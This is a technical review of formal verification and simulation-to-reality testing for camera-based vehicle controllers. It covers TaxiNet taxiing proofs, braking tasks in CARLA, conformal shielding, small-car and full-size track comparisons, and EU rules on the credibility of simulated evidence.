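The researchers also tracked the set of possible states forwards in time, starting from all positions on the runway and headings up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set shrank to a small region near the centreline and stayed there.

Both proofs apply to every image the generator can produce. Some generated images had visible flaws when a latent was near the end of its range, so Katz and colleagues narrowed both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8. To check whether the generator could still produce realistic views, they computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. In the worst match, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. However, all the training images came from one 200 m stretch of runway, so the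 proofs do not cover a runway crossing like the one where TaxiNet failed. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work.

### Why early proofs left many states open

The calculation in step 3 overestimates the set of reachable states. In the example, the steering angle of −2.5 degrees probably belongs to the state farthest from the centreline with the largest heading error, but the program combines it with a heading of 0 degrees, and that pair may never occur. Recording whole cells then enlarges the set further at every step.

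Cai and colleagues reduced both errors. They tracked which steering angle belongs to which state, and they joined two steps of the loop into one large network so that the program rounds up to whole cells less often. In the taxiing task, with the same aircraft and generator, the final region near the centreline shrank from 661 cells with the older method to 240.

They also introduced a harder task, in which a car has to brake for a stationary vehicle. The grid covers distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s in 10,000 cells. With greyscale images and 20 decisions per second, simulations found failures in 3,463 cells. When the program rounded after every step, it proved no cell safe, even for a distant, almost stationary car. A cell is 60 cm long, and a slow car moves only a few centimetres per step, but rounding extended the car's possible positions to the whole of the next cell. After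 enough steps, those positions could include the obstacle. Joining three steps let the program prove 2,669 cells safe, which left 3,868 undecided.

When the car made only five decisions per second, just 3.5% of the cells remained undecided, even though slightly more cells led to crashes. An undecided cell therefore often results from the limits of the proof method rather than a fault in the car.

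### World models

A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so a verification program has to allow a wide range of values for them and may consider images the camera would never produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the latents. Its world model, a learned model that predicts what the system will observe, produces exactly one image for each state.

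Their training also concentrates on what matters to the controller. They cover small patches of each image to find out which pixels change the controller's command, and give errors in those pixels more weight. A second term penalises any difference between the commands for the real and the generated image:

$$
L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert C(\hat{I}) - C(I)\big\rVert^2
$$

Here $I$ is the simulator's image, $\hat{I}$ the generated one, $C$ the controller and $\lambda$ the weight of the second term. In a simulated task where a small car must climb a hill, this term reduced the average deviation from the original simulation from 3.05% of the state range to 0.07%. On a braking task in CARLA, the deviation fell only from 5.28% to 4.45%. Across four tasks, the computed ranges of the robustness value were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

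However, a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in light or weather. For the taxiing aircraft, it could not show both a dash and a gap in the centerline at the same position and heading, and Julian and colleagues traced the failures they found to the gaps.

Akinwande and colleagues restore the latents but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking task, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the picture. The latent $z$ rescales and shifts only the last set of image features and then the image itself. With $h$ for either of these, the formula is:

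$$
h' = \big(1 + \gamma(z)\big)\,h + \beta(z)
$$

The functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned during training. This design suits changes in brightness and colour but is probably less suited to a shadow that moves across the picture, such as the one that disturbed TaxiNet in the afternoon.

The training images came from 240 closed-loop runs in CARLA, so they show views that occur while the car brakes. The controller used the true distance in these runs, however, so views that occur only after a bad estimate may be rare. Each run had a fixed sun altitude, but the proof allows the altitude to change at every step, even from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. This makes the proof harder than necessary, but it is still valid for a fixed sun.

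For each cell, the verification procedure goes through these stages:

1. **Falsify.** Simulate thousands of random starts and latents with the surrogate. If one leads to a crash, mark the cell as failed.
2. **Bound forward.** Compute regions that contain all possible states, step by step, until the car has certainly stopped or might have crashed.
3. **Refine.** If the result is unclear, split the cell into smaller ones and try again. If necessary, join several steps, as Cai and colleagues did.
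4. **Bound backward.** Start from the crash and compute all the states that could lead to it. If the forward region at some step contains none of them, the cell is safe.

The table shows the results for the 10,000 cells.

| Images and surrogate | Procedure | Proved safe | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, same GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
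| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, so the improvement comes from the procedure. All but one of the 3,868 previously open cells turned out to be safe. The backward stage decided more than half of the safe cells. In the colour version, the procedure has decided over 80% of the cells, and the researchers have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided ones.

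Most of the failed cells provide little information about perception, because the car would crash even if it braked fully from the start. This is true for roughly 32% of the combinations of distance and speed in the grid. At full braking, the car decelerates at 7.9 m/s², so it needs about 25 m to stop from 20 m/s.

To get the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues also had to replace the benchmark's attention-based perception network, a type that verification tools handle poorly, with a convolutional one. In a separate comparison, ten hours of verification on one graphics processor proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 17 cm compared with 38 cm for the convolutional network, so engineers may have to choose between a more accurate network and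 one that is easier to verify.

Akinwande and colleagues did not run their verification procedure on the taxiing task, and report only how closely the generated images match X-Plane's. Their best model had a structural similarity of 0.904, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.849 for the simplified GAN of Katz and colleagues.

### Measured error rates

The size of the network hardly matters to a proof that uses an error model. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. They counted how often the full-size TaxiNet network confused one class with another in their open-loop test on 11,108 images. The table shows the results for heading.

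| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

More worryingly, when the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it on the centreline in 38% of the images.

The researchers used these percentages as probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random, applies the controller's rule and moves the aircraft to its next class. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the exact probability that this model reaches a forbidden state. For an aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the published model gives a probability of about 0.9% for leaving the taxiway within three moves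 and about 1.7% for turning beyond the 35-degree limit.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects images that resemble earlier mistakes. When it rejects an image, the system takes a new picture. The guard rejected 18% of the images, and with it the two probabilities fall to about 0.4% and 0.8%. These estimates may be too optimistic, because in the model, each new picture is independent of the rejected one. If a shadow caused the rejection, the next picture will probably contain it too.

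The percentages are estimates from a limited number of images. A second program, FACT, accounted for this uncertainty by computing intervals for the failure probability at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a model with 30 steps, but FACT could not analyze more than four steps, which allow three moves, within two hours. Even for four steps, the researchers had to leave out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never misclassified a left heading as a right one in 2,101 images, but by the $3/n$ rule the true rate could be as high as 0.14%.

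The result is therefore a failure probability with a stated confidence, not a proof that failures are impossible. It depends on the images being a representative, independent sample of those encountered in service, and on conditions staying the same. The model also draws a new error at every step, so the confidence interval does not account for errors that persist from one frame to the next, which are more dangerous.

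### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the safety requirement and work out which perception errors are acceptable. A perception contract specifies a set of permitted estimates for each true state. These sets must be chosen so that the vehicle is safe whenever every estimate is permitted, and so that the real network's estimates stay within them.

For example, suppose that in the taxiing model the contract permits position errors of up to 0.8 m and heading errors of up to 1 degree. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, then stays within about 1.4 m of it, whatever the order of the errors. This meets Boeing's limit of 1.5 m. The network that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested could not meet this contract, because its average position error was 1.185 m.

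Hsieh and colleagues developed this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021; journal version 2022). They first fit the centre of each permitted set to data from the real perception system, using a separate linear formula for each region of the state space. They then analyse the controller to choose set sizes and shapes that make the whole system provably safe. Finally, they measure how well the sets match the real perception system's estimates.

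A contract differs from a "weakest assumption", the least strict requirement on perception that still makes the system safe, because the contract's centre is fitted to data. Researchers have used weakest assumptions to analyse a system based on TaxiNet. According to *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which applies contracts to automated landing, weakest assumptions take no account of the actual perception system. A weakest assumption is therefore valid for any network, but it may require accuracy where a given network is weak and allow errors that network never makes.

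The safety condition is proved mathematically, but researchers check the condition on the network only on collected data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that this is because perception systems depend on their surroundings in such complex ways. Even if 3,000 independent images all satisfy the contract, the failure rate could still be 0.1% per image, which at ten images per second is one violation every 100 seconds on average.

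### Conformal shielding

A contract fixes the permitted errors in advance. Conformal prediction instead gives each image its own set of possible states, which is larger when the network is less certain. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies this method to the simulated taxiing robot, whose network assigns a probability to each position and heading class.

Conformal calibration turns these probabilities into sets of classes. In its usual form, engineers set aside labelled images that the network has not trained on, here 15% of 5,500, or 825. They score each image as one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct class. For sets that should contain the correct class 95% of the time, they use the 785th smallest score as the threshold. The set for a new image includes every class whose score is at or below this threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and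 the network gives 70% to the centre, 25% to the left and 5% to the right, the set contains the centre and the left.

The guarantee is

$$
P\big(s \in \hat{\rho}(o)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha
$$

where $o$ is the new image, $s$ the true state, $\hat{\rho}(o)$ the set and $\alpha$ the permitted share of misses. It requires no assumption about how the network works, but the new images and the calibration images must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A set calibrated in daylight has no guarantee at dusk. The guarantee is also an average over all images, so the sets could contain the truth in 99% of the images near the centreline but only 70% of those near the edge. Even if misses are independent, the chance that all the sets in a 30-step run contain the truth is only $0.95^{30}$, or 21%.

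The shield is a program that blocks dangerous actions. It permits an action only if the action is acceptable for every state in the set. For each state, it checks the probability of failure over the next five steps, assuming perfect perception and the safest choices from then on. If no action is acceptable for all the states, the robot is stuck and needs a fallback, such as stopping or asking a person for help.

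The researchers compared this method with a shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. Raising the target from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer, but the sets became so large that the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. At 95%, the robot could complete more runs with the conformal shield than with the simpler one.

The study proves a safety bound only for a shield with perfect perception. If each permitted action has a failure probability of at most $\lambda$, and the robot starts safely and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within $n$ steps is at most

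$$
1 - (1-\lambda)^n
$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the strictest setting tested, the bound is 96% after 30 steps, which is too weak to be useful.

The researchers have not yet established a guarantee for imperfect perception, even for a single action. The calibration images show the robot at random positions, but the shield influences where the robot goes and therefore which images it receives, so the two sets of images are no longer exchangeable. The researchers suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in use and repeating the process, but leave this for future work.

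### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What has been established | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, taxiing | The aircraft stays on the runway from the proved cells, for every image the generator can produce | The generator can reproduce the camera's views |
| World model, colour braking | The car stops in time from 4,677 cells, for every generated image with the sun at 0 to 90 degrees | The model matches the camera, and rounding errors in the computed bounds are harmless |
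| Measured error rates | An interval for the probability of failure within three moves | Representative images, independent errors, no unobserved kinds of error |
| Perception contract | The vehicle is safe while all estimates are in the permitted sets | The network keeps to the contract, which researchers have only tested |
| Conformal prediction | The set contains the true state in at least 95% of images on average | New images are exchangeable with the calibration images |

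The image generators described here were trained on simulated images. Proofs that rely on them may not hold for a real vehicle, because the generators differ from the simulator and the simulator differs from reality.

Engineers can measure how much the model's images differ from the simulator's, but a small difference is not necessarily harmless. Images from Akinwande and colleagues' best taxiing model differ from X-Plane's by a root mean square of 0.032 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Julian and colleagues steered an aircraft off the taxiway by changing each pixel by at most 0.028, though they calculated those changes to do the most harm. It is therefore more relevant to compare the network's estimates or commands on the model's images with those on the simulator's, as Geng and colleagues do.

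A proof about a surrogate cannot close the gap between the simulator and reality, because the proof does not include the real camera. Engineers could avoid the simulator by fitting an error model to photographs from a real runway, but they would have to measure the aircraft's true position for every photograph, including those taken near the runway's edge, where aircraft rarely taxi.

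## How well simulated results agree with real ones

Engineers run the same test in simulation and in the real world to find out how often the results differ. This requires a real vehicle, a test site and a simulated copy of that site. Engineers can then compare the two runs at several points, from single images to the final result.

### Where the gap arises

Every model in a simulation can contribute to the reality gap. The table uses the six components from the 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, with examples mainly from the comparisons described below.

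| Component | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Scene | The same coordinates mark slightly different spots on a runway in different image sources |
| Other road users | A dummy pedestrian that a person starts by hand sets off earlier or later than the simulated one |
| Sensing | A simulated lidar returns fewer points than a real one |
| Localisation | A satellite navigation error makes the real car start in a slightly different place |
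| Vehicle dynamics | A simulated car turns more tightly than the real one with the same steering command |
| Computing hardware | The driving software runs on a different computer in the laboratory than in the car, so its commands come at different times |

In a closed-loop test, differences between the simulation and the real world affect one another. If a simulated car turns too tightly, its camera soon captures different views, and the network may then make errors it would not have made on the real road. Engineers can separate the causes by replacing one simulated component at a time with the real one, or by passing the ground truth to the controller in both simulated and real tests.

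### Images, estimates, paths and verdicts

Researchers can compare the images from simulated and real runs, the network's outputs for matching images, the vehicle's paths, or the verdicts on whether the vehicle met its specification. Good agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the next.

Two simulated images of a runway can have the same pixel error but affect a perception network differently. Suppose both differ from a photograph by a root mean square of 0.05 per pixel, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, every pixel is 0.05 too bright, which may well have little effect on the network's output. In the other, 99% of the pixels match the photograph, but the remaining 1%, which should show a dash of the centreline, are 0.5 too dark, so the image lacks a marking that the network needs.

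Perception outputs can be similar in simulation and reality even when the aircraft's paths differ, because a small constant error can move an aircraft farther than a large one that keeps changing sign. Similar paths can also lead to different test verdicts. If an aircraft strays 1.4 m from the centreline in simulation and 1.6 m in reality, the paths are only 20 cm apart, but the aircraft meets Boeing's 1.5 m requirement only in simulation. If it strays 0.2 m in simulation and 1.2 m in reality, it meets the requirement in both, although the paths are a metre apart.

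Engineers who want to rely on simulated verdicts therefore have to compare them directly with real ones. The other comparisons help explain disagreements and can reveal when two verdicts agree only by chance.

### False confidence and false alarms

A simulation result can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality, and engineers may spend time trying to fix a fault that exists only in the simulator. False confidence arises when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, so a dangerous fault may reach the finished vehicle.

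In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size car to repeat simulated tests on a test track. The table gives the number of track runs with each combination of simulation and track verdicts.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe in simulation** | Confirmed failure: 5 runs | False alarm: 3 runs |
| **Safe in simulation** | False confidence: 1 run | Confirmed success: 14 runs |

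The car, a Lincoln MKZ running the Apollo driving software, had to turn right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed the road, paused and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of the test site in the LGSVL driving simulator from laser scans and photographs. They simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulations.

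From these simulations, the researchers picked two unsafe cases, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe ones. They ran each case two to five times on the track with a dummy pedestrian, 23 runs in all. In one run, the car hit the dummy because Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second. Of the other five unsafe runs, the researchers attributed four to Apollo's planning, which kept switching between yielding and driving on, and one to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk.

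The false confidence came from one of the cases close to unsafe ones. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 m away from the pedestrian. On the track, it came within 1.94 m in one run but stayed more than 5.7 m away in the other two. All five track runs of the clearly safe cases were safe.

The rates are uncertain because there were so few runs. Five confirmed failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 91%. Repeated runs of the same case are also not fully independent. Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment rather than the simulator, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

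To remove this source of error, the researchers measured the actual timing in four track runs and used it to simulate each run again, five times. The simulated and real paths looked similar, but their largest deviations were between 5 and 11, on a measure that treats one second of delay as equal to one metre of distance. The largest deviations between the five simulations of each run averaged only 1 to 4, so non-determinism explains only part of the difference. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers conclude that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

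Even a low rate of false confidence can matter more than a high rate of false alarms, because most simulated runs are safe. If the rates in the table applied to all 1,294 simulated cases, the share of unsafe runs in reality would be

$$
0.02 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{15} \approx 0.013 + 0.065 = 0.078
$$

About five sixths of these failures would come from cases that looked safe in simulation. The total of 7.8% is probably too high, because 10 of the 15 track runs of such cases were deliberately close to unsafe ones. But engineers who test only simulated failures on the track would never find out how many real failures the simulator misses.

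### Small cars in real and simulated rooms

Comparing simulated and real results is cheaper with small-scale cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. The survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites this study as evidence that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to the physical car.

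In a 2025 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues looked for the causes of differences between simulated and real results. They tested two driving systems on a DonkeyCar with a camera and a lidar. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system used the lidar to detect obstacles, then planned a path around them. Both had to follow a lane and avoid obstacles in software-in-the-loop tests, in vehicle-in-the-loop tests with simulated sensor data, in mixed reality, and with the real car among real obstacles. In mixed reality, simulated obstacles are added to a real car's sensor data.

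The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving the lane.

| System and course | Real car | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
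| Modular, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

On the easy course, every kind of test gave the right verdict, so a comparison limited to easy conditions would have missed the simulator's errors. For the end-to-end system, those errors were all false alarms on the hard course, but in the unfamiliar room the simulator erred only by passing the system when it should have failed. Engineers therefore cannot correct for the gap by assuming that the simulator is always too strict or always too lenient.

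The end-to-end network learned from real images of the room with the easy and hard courses. It drove well on real images of that room but badly on simulated ones. The unfamiliar real room had a different floor and a cluttered background, which made the network fail. The researchers suspect that the simulator's unchanging visuals hid this difference.

The vehicle-in-the-loop column helps separate the effect of simulated images from that of simulated dynamics. A real car replaced the simulated dynamics, but the end-to-end system failed all five runs on the hard course because it still received simulated images. When it received real images with only the obstacles added, it passed all five.

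The researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs on the hard course both in simulation and in reality, so perception errors had caused the real failures. The simulator had not reproduced these errors because its lidar data were too clean. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths also fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, without either turning back.

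The simulated dynamics were inaccurate too. Given the same steering commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 45% smaller than the real car's. This mattered less than the perception errors, but the cars were light and slow. Dynamics errors could matter more for a full-size car braking hard on a wet road.

### What researchers measure

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 of the 4,195 publications that a database search returned in May 2026. In 76% of the 235, researchers try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making scenarios, other road users or sensor data more realistic, and 94% report some kind of measurement or validation.

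Only 61 of the 235 studies (26%) report metrics from more than one of four families: sensor or perception data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. The other 74% therefore cannot show, for example, whether more realistic images also led to more accurate verdicts. Even the 61 may not show this, because a study can report improvements in both without showing that one caused the other.

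The survey covers only peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards. Companies may have made more thorough comparisons that they have not published.

### Calibration and image translation

The oldest way to bring simulated results closer to real ones is calibration, in which engineers measure a real sensor or vehicle and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the measurements. For a camera, they might photograph test charts to measure blur and noise. The survey describes a study that used real measurements to calibrate models of a lidar and of the water that cars spray up from a wet road.

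A calibrated model is reliable only under the conditions in which engineers calibrated it. The simulated small car's turning radius was 14% too small in right turns and 45% too small in left turns. The researchers suspect that the car model's developers calibrated it only on right turns. A camera model calibrated at noon could similarly be inaccurate at dusk.

In image translation, a neural network learns to redraw the simulator's rendered images in the style of real photographs while keeping the layout of the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have tested such methods on single networks rather than complete driving systems. They point out that the methods do not correct errors in the vehicle dynamics and often miss failures of the whole system.

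The translation network can also introduce errors. If it learned from photographs taken on cloudy days, for example, it might soften the aircraft's shadow, which caused one of TaxiNet's failures. The images would look more realistic, but the simulation would no longer reproduce the failure.

### Streets reconstructed from recordings

Engineers can also build the simulated scene from a recording of a real drive. Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, describe a tool that turns camera images and the car's recorded positions into a CARLA scenario:

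1. It detects parked cars in the recording and lets the user correct their positions.
2. It builds the road from OpenStreetMap, a free online map.
3. It trains a Gaussian splatting model, which represents the street as a large number of soft, coloured blobs and can draw it from new viewpoints.
4. During a test, CARLA computes the car's motion, and the splatting model draws what the camera would see.

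A neural network steered a Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m residential street in Munich at 20 km/h, using camera images. The researchers then repeated the drive in two simulations, one with ordinary CARLA images and one with images from the splatting model.

| Measure | Real street | CARLA images | Splatting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed drives | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Perceptual difference from real images (lower is better) | – | 0.757 | 0.488 |
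| Share of the path outside the driving corridor | 0% | – | 67.3% |

The car failed after about a fifth of the route in every run with CARLA's own images but completed every run with the reconstructed ones, so the false alarms disappeared. However, it spent two thirds of the drive outside the corridor that the researchers used for comparison, and was 49 cm outside on average during that time. The same deviation could have caused a collision on a narrower street or with a parked car in a different place.

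The experiment also could not show whether the simulation would pass a system that fails on the real road, because the real car never failed. To test this, the researchers would need to find a street where the real system fails and check whether it also fails in the reconstruction. Three successful runs provide little evidence about reliability, since a system that fails 60% of the time would still have a 6% chance of passing all three.

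Reconstruction works best near the recorded path, since the recording contains little information about how the street looks from other positions. The current version of Cam2Sim also reconstructs only parked vehicles, so engineers cannot use it to recreate a recorded encounter with moving traffic.

Automated vehicle developers can train larger simulators on recordings from whole fleets. If a developer publishes a single realism percentage for such a simulator, engineers need to know what it measures and which drives it averages. A simulator that reproduced 99% of drives perfectly could score 99% and still be wrong in every drive with a low sun. Its test results would then be unreliable in conditions where cameras have trouble.

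Mixed reality avoids most of the image problem because nearly the whole picture comes from a real camera. It produced the same number of failures as the real tests in all six rows of the small-car table, although some happened in different places. However, it needs a real vehicle and runs only in real time, so engineers cannot use it to run thousands of tests in parallel.

### Agreement between simulators

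Comparing verdicts from several simulators can help sort flaky tests and may also reveal errors specific to one simulator. This helps less if the simulators have the same errors.

Suppose each of two simulators misses 20% of real failures. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4% of them. If both miss failures for the same reason, such as leaving out glare on the lens, they miss the same 20%, and the second simulator adds nothing. Most pairs will fall in between.

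Engineers also have to decide what to do when two simulators give different results. If they count only failures that occur in both, they get fewer false alarms but miss more real failures than if they count those that occur in either. For a safety test, it is more cautious to investigate every failure and use agreement between the simulators only to decide which to investigate first.

### Runway images from different sources

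For aircraft, researchers have compared image sources in open-loop tests of runway detectors. The public dataset *LARD* (2023) contains mostly synthetic images and some hand-labelled images from videos of real landings.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) extended the synthetic part to about 110,000 images of 260 airports. The images come from the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator, the satellite image services ArcGIS and Bing Maps, and Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite images with 3D models of buildings. The researchers generated images from the same aircraft positions in all five sources. The runways did not line up exactly across sources, and an error of a few metres at a corner would have made the labels useless, so they had to measure the runway corners separately for each source.

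They then trained eleven detectors of the same type: five on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five. They reserved half of the airports for testing, so no detector could succeed by memorizing a runway.

- The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all other sources. The researchers attribute this to the simulator's particular runway models and textures.
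- The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images, which are both flat satellite pictures. They did less well on Flight Simulator and Google Earth images.
- The Google Earth detector was the best of those trained on one source.
- The detector trained on all five sources had the best average, and leaving out any source made the average worse.

The poor result for X-Plane matters for TaxiNet because its retrained versions were trained and tested only on X-Plane images. A runway detector trained and tested that way would also have seemed accurate until someone tried it on other images. Taxiing is a different task, so this result can't be used to estimate how much worse TaxiNet would do on images from other sources, but testing it on some would be an easy first check.

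Good results on several synthetic sources do not establish that a detector works on real footage. In a separate experiment, a detector achieved an average precision of 0.967 out of 1 on runways at airports it had not trained on, but the test images were also synthetic. In a presentation also titled *LARD 2.0*, Pagetti, Bougacha and colleagues (2025) show a detector trained on all five sources running on real cockpit video of a landing in Lanzarote. The airport was not in the dataset, but the presentation gives no score, and one sunny landing would be weak evidence even with a score. The extended dataset is limited to good weather, partly because some of its sources cannot simulate night or bad weather.

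### Do failures in world models transfer to reality?

The question of whether simulated results match real ones also applies to world models, such as the learned cameras used in formal verification. Akinwande and colleagues write that failures found in world models have been shown to transfer to real systems. They cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), but that study did not test whether such failures transfer.

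Ward and colleagues built a runtime monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on recordings of successful work. The monitor raised an alarm when the model's predictions of what would happen next became unusually uncertain. In tests on recordings of the real robot, it detected 95% of the failures, such as dropped cables, and raised no alarm in 88% of the successful recordings. These averages come from only nine failures and seven successes.

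The study by Ward and colleagues is evidence that a world model can help recognise real failures as they happen. It does not support the claim about transfer, because they did not search for failures in the world model and then check whether the real robot failed in the same way. To test that claim, engineers would find failures and successes in the world model, repeat both with the real system, and fill in the table of verdicts, much as in the pedestrian experiment.

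### Why agreement cannot support claims about very rare failures

Even a simulator that agrees with reality in every available test may be badly wrong about rare failures. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of real execution traces and $Q$ that of simulated ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event $A$:

$$
\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A \,\lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert
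$$

A failure $F$ is one such event, so its real probability can be no higher than

$$
P(F) \le Q(F) + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)
$$

Suppose a simulation gives a failure probability of one in a billion and the total variation distance is 0.01, which would be a very good match for images and traffic. The real probability could be as high as about 1%, or ten million times the simulated one. To support a claim of one in a billion with this inequality alone, the distance would have to be about one in a billion or less.

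Engineers need an enormous number of real runs to measure such a small distance. If one landing in a billion had a reflection on the wet runway that the simulator never produces and that always makes the network fail, they would need about three billion real landings for a 95% chance of recording even one such case. By the zero-failure bound, they would need the same number to demonstrate that failure rate without a simulator.

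The total variation distance is the largest difference in probability over all events, and the difference in the probability of the actual failure may be much smaller. If the simulator draws clouds in slightly the wrong shapes, almost every trace differs from reality, but the aircraft may behave the same. Engineers can therefore get a tighter bound by comparing only the quantities that matter for the specification, such as the largest distance from the centreline. They can also use a physical argument to show that a particular difference is harmless.

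This makes the inequality less pessimistic for ordinary failures. It helps little with very rare ones, because engineers have the fewest recordings of the conditions that cause them to check the simulator against. An argument about the system's design can add support, for example if an independent sensor would have to fail at the same time, but that support does not come from the agreement between simulated and real runs.

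### What an imperfect simulator can still do

A simulator can help find faults even if its estimate of the failure probability is inaccurate. In the pedestrian test, eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half day for about 25 runs. If randomly chosen settings had been unsafe on the track as rarely as in simulation (2%), eight runs would have had only a 15% chance of including an unsafe one. Of the eight runs chosen using the simulation, five were unsafe. A collision with the dummy on the track is a real failure, however accurate the simulator was.

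Comparing two designs can also be easier than estimating the failure rate of one, because the better design may still come out ahead if the simulator makes the task slightly too easy for both. But for the small cars on the hard course, the ranking reversed. In simulation, the modular system failed none of its eight runs and the end-to-end system failed all five. In reality, the modular system failed four of eight runs and the end-to-end system failed none of five. One system used a camera and the other a lidar, so the simulator's errors affected them differently. A ranking is more trustworthy for two versions of the same system, although a version trained on the simulator's own images may have an unfair advantage.

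Engineers can obtain conservative bounds on performance without relying on simulated images, the weakest part of the simulator. For a taxiing system, they could measure the network's errors on photographs of a real runway, then simulate much larger errors, including ones that persist for many frames. If the aircraft still stays within 1.5 m of the centreline, the result depends on the vehicle dynamics and on the assumption that real errors stay within the simulated limits, but not on how realistic the simulated images are.

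Matched tests can provide a bound as well. Every real failure either also fails in simulation or is a case of false confidence, so

$$
P(F) \le Q(F) + P(\text{passes in simulation, fails in reality})
$$

Suppose engineers run 300 independent tests, each both in simulation and in the real world, under conditions sampled from those in service. If no test passes in simulation but fails in the real world, they can be 95% confident that the probability of such a mismatch is at most 1%. If the system fails in 0.1% of a very large number of simulated runs, its real failure probability is then at most about 1.1%, with the same confidence.

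If all 300 real runs succeeded, they would support a bound of 1% by themselves, so the simulation would add nothing for that version of the system. It becomes useful when engineers change the software and want to reuse the earlier comparison instead of repeating the real tests. They must then assume that the new version is no more prone to false confidence than the old one. This is plausible for a small change to the controller but much less so for a retrained network, whose output may depend on image details that did not affect the old network.

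## What road vehicle regulators require of simulated evidence

A manufacturer needs type approval before selling a new vehicle type in the European Union. An authority checks the type against technical rules and, if it complies, issues a certificate that covers every vehicle of that type.

Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer can include simulated results in its evidence if it shows that the simulation is credible. Annex III, Part 4 explains how to do this. The credibility assessment ends by defining the range of uses for the simulation. For example, an authority might accept a simulator as evidence about braking on a dry road but not in heavy rain.

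### The credibility assessment

The assessment covers five properties of the simulation. The last column gives examples for a simulated camera.

| Property | Question | Example for a simulated camera |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the simulation do, and what are the risks of using it? | Can it draw glare and worn road markings? |
| Accuracy | How well does it reproduce real data? | Does the network detect pedestrians about as often as in photographs? |
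| Correctness | How sound are its data and algorithms? | Do shadows fall where the sun's position would put them? |
| Usability | What training and experience do its users need? | Do they know which weather settings nobody has checked? |
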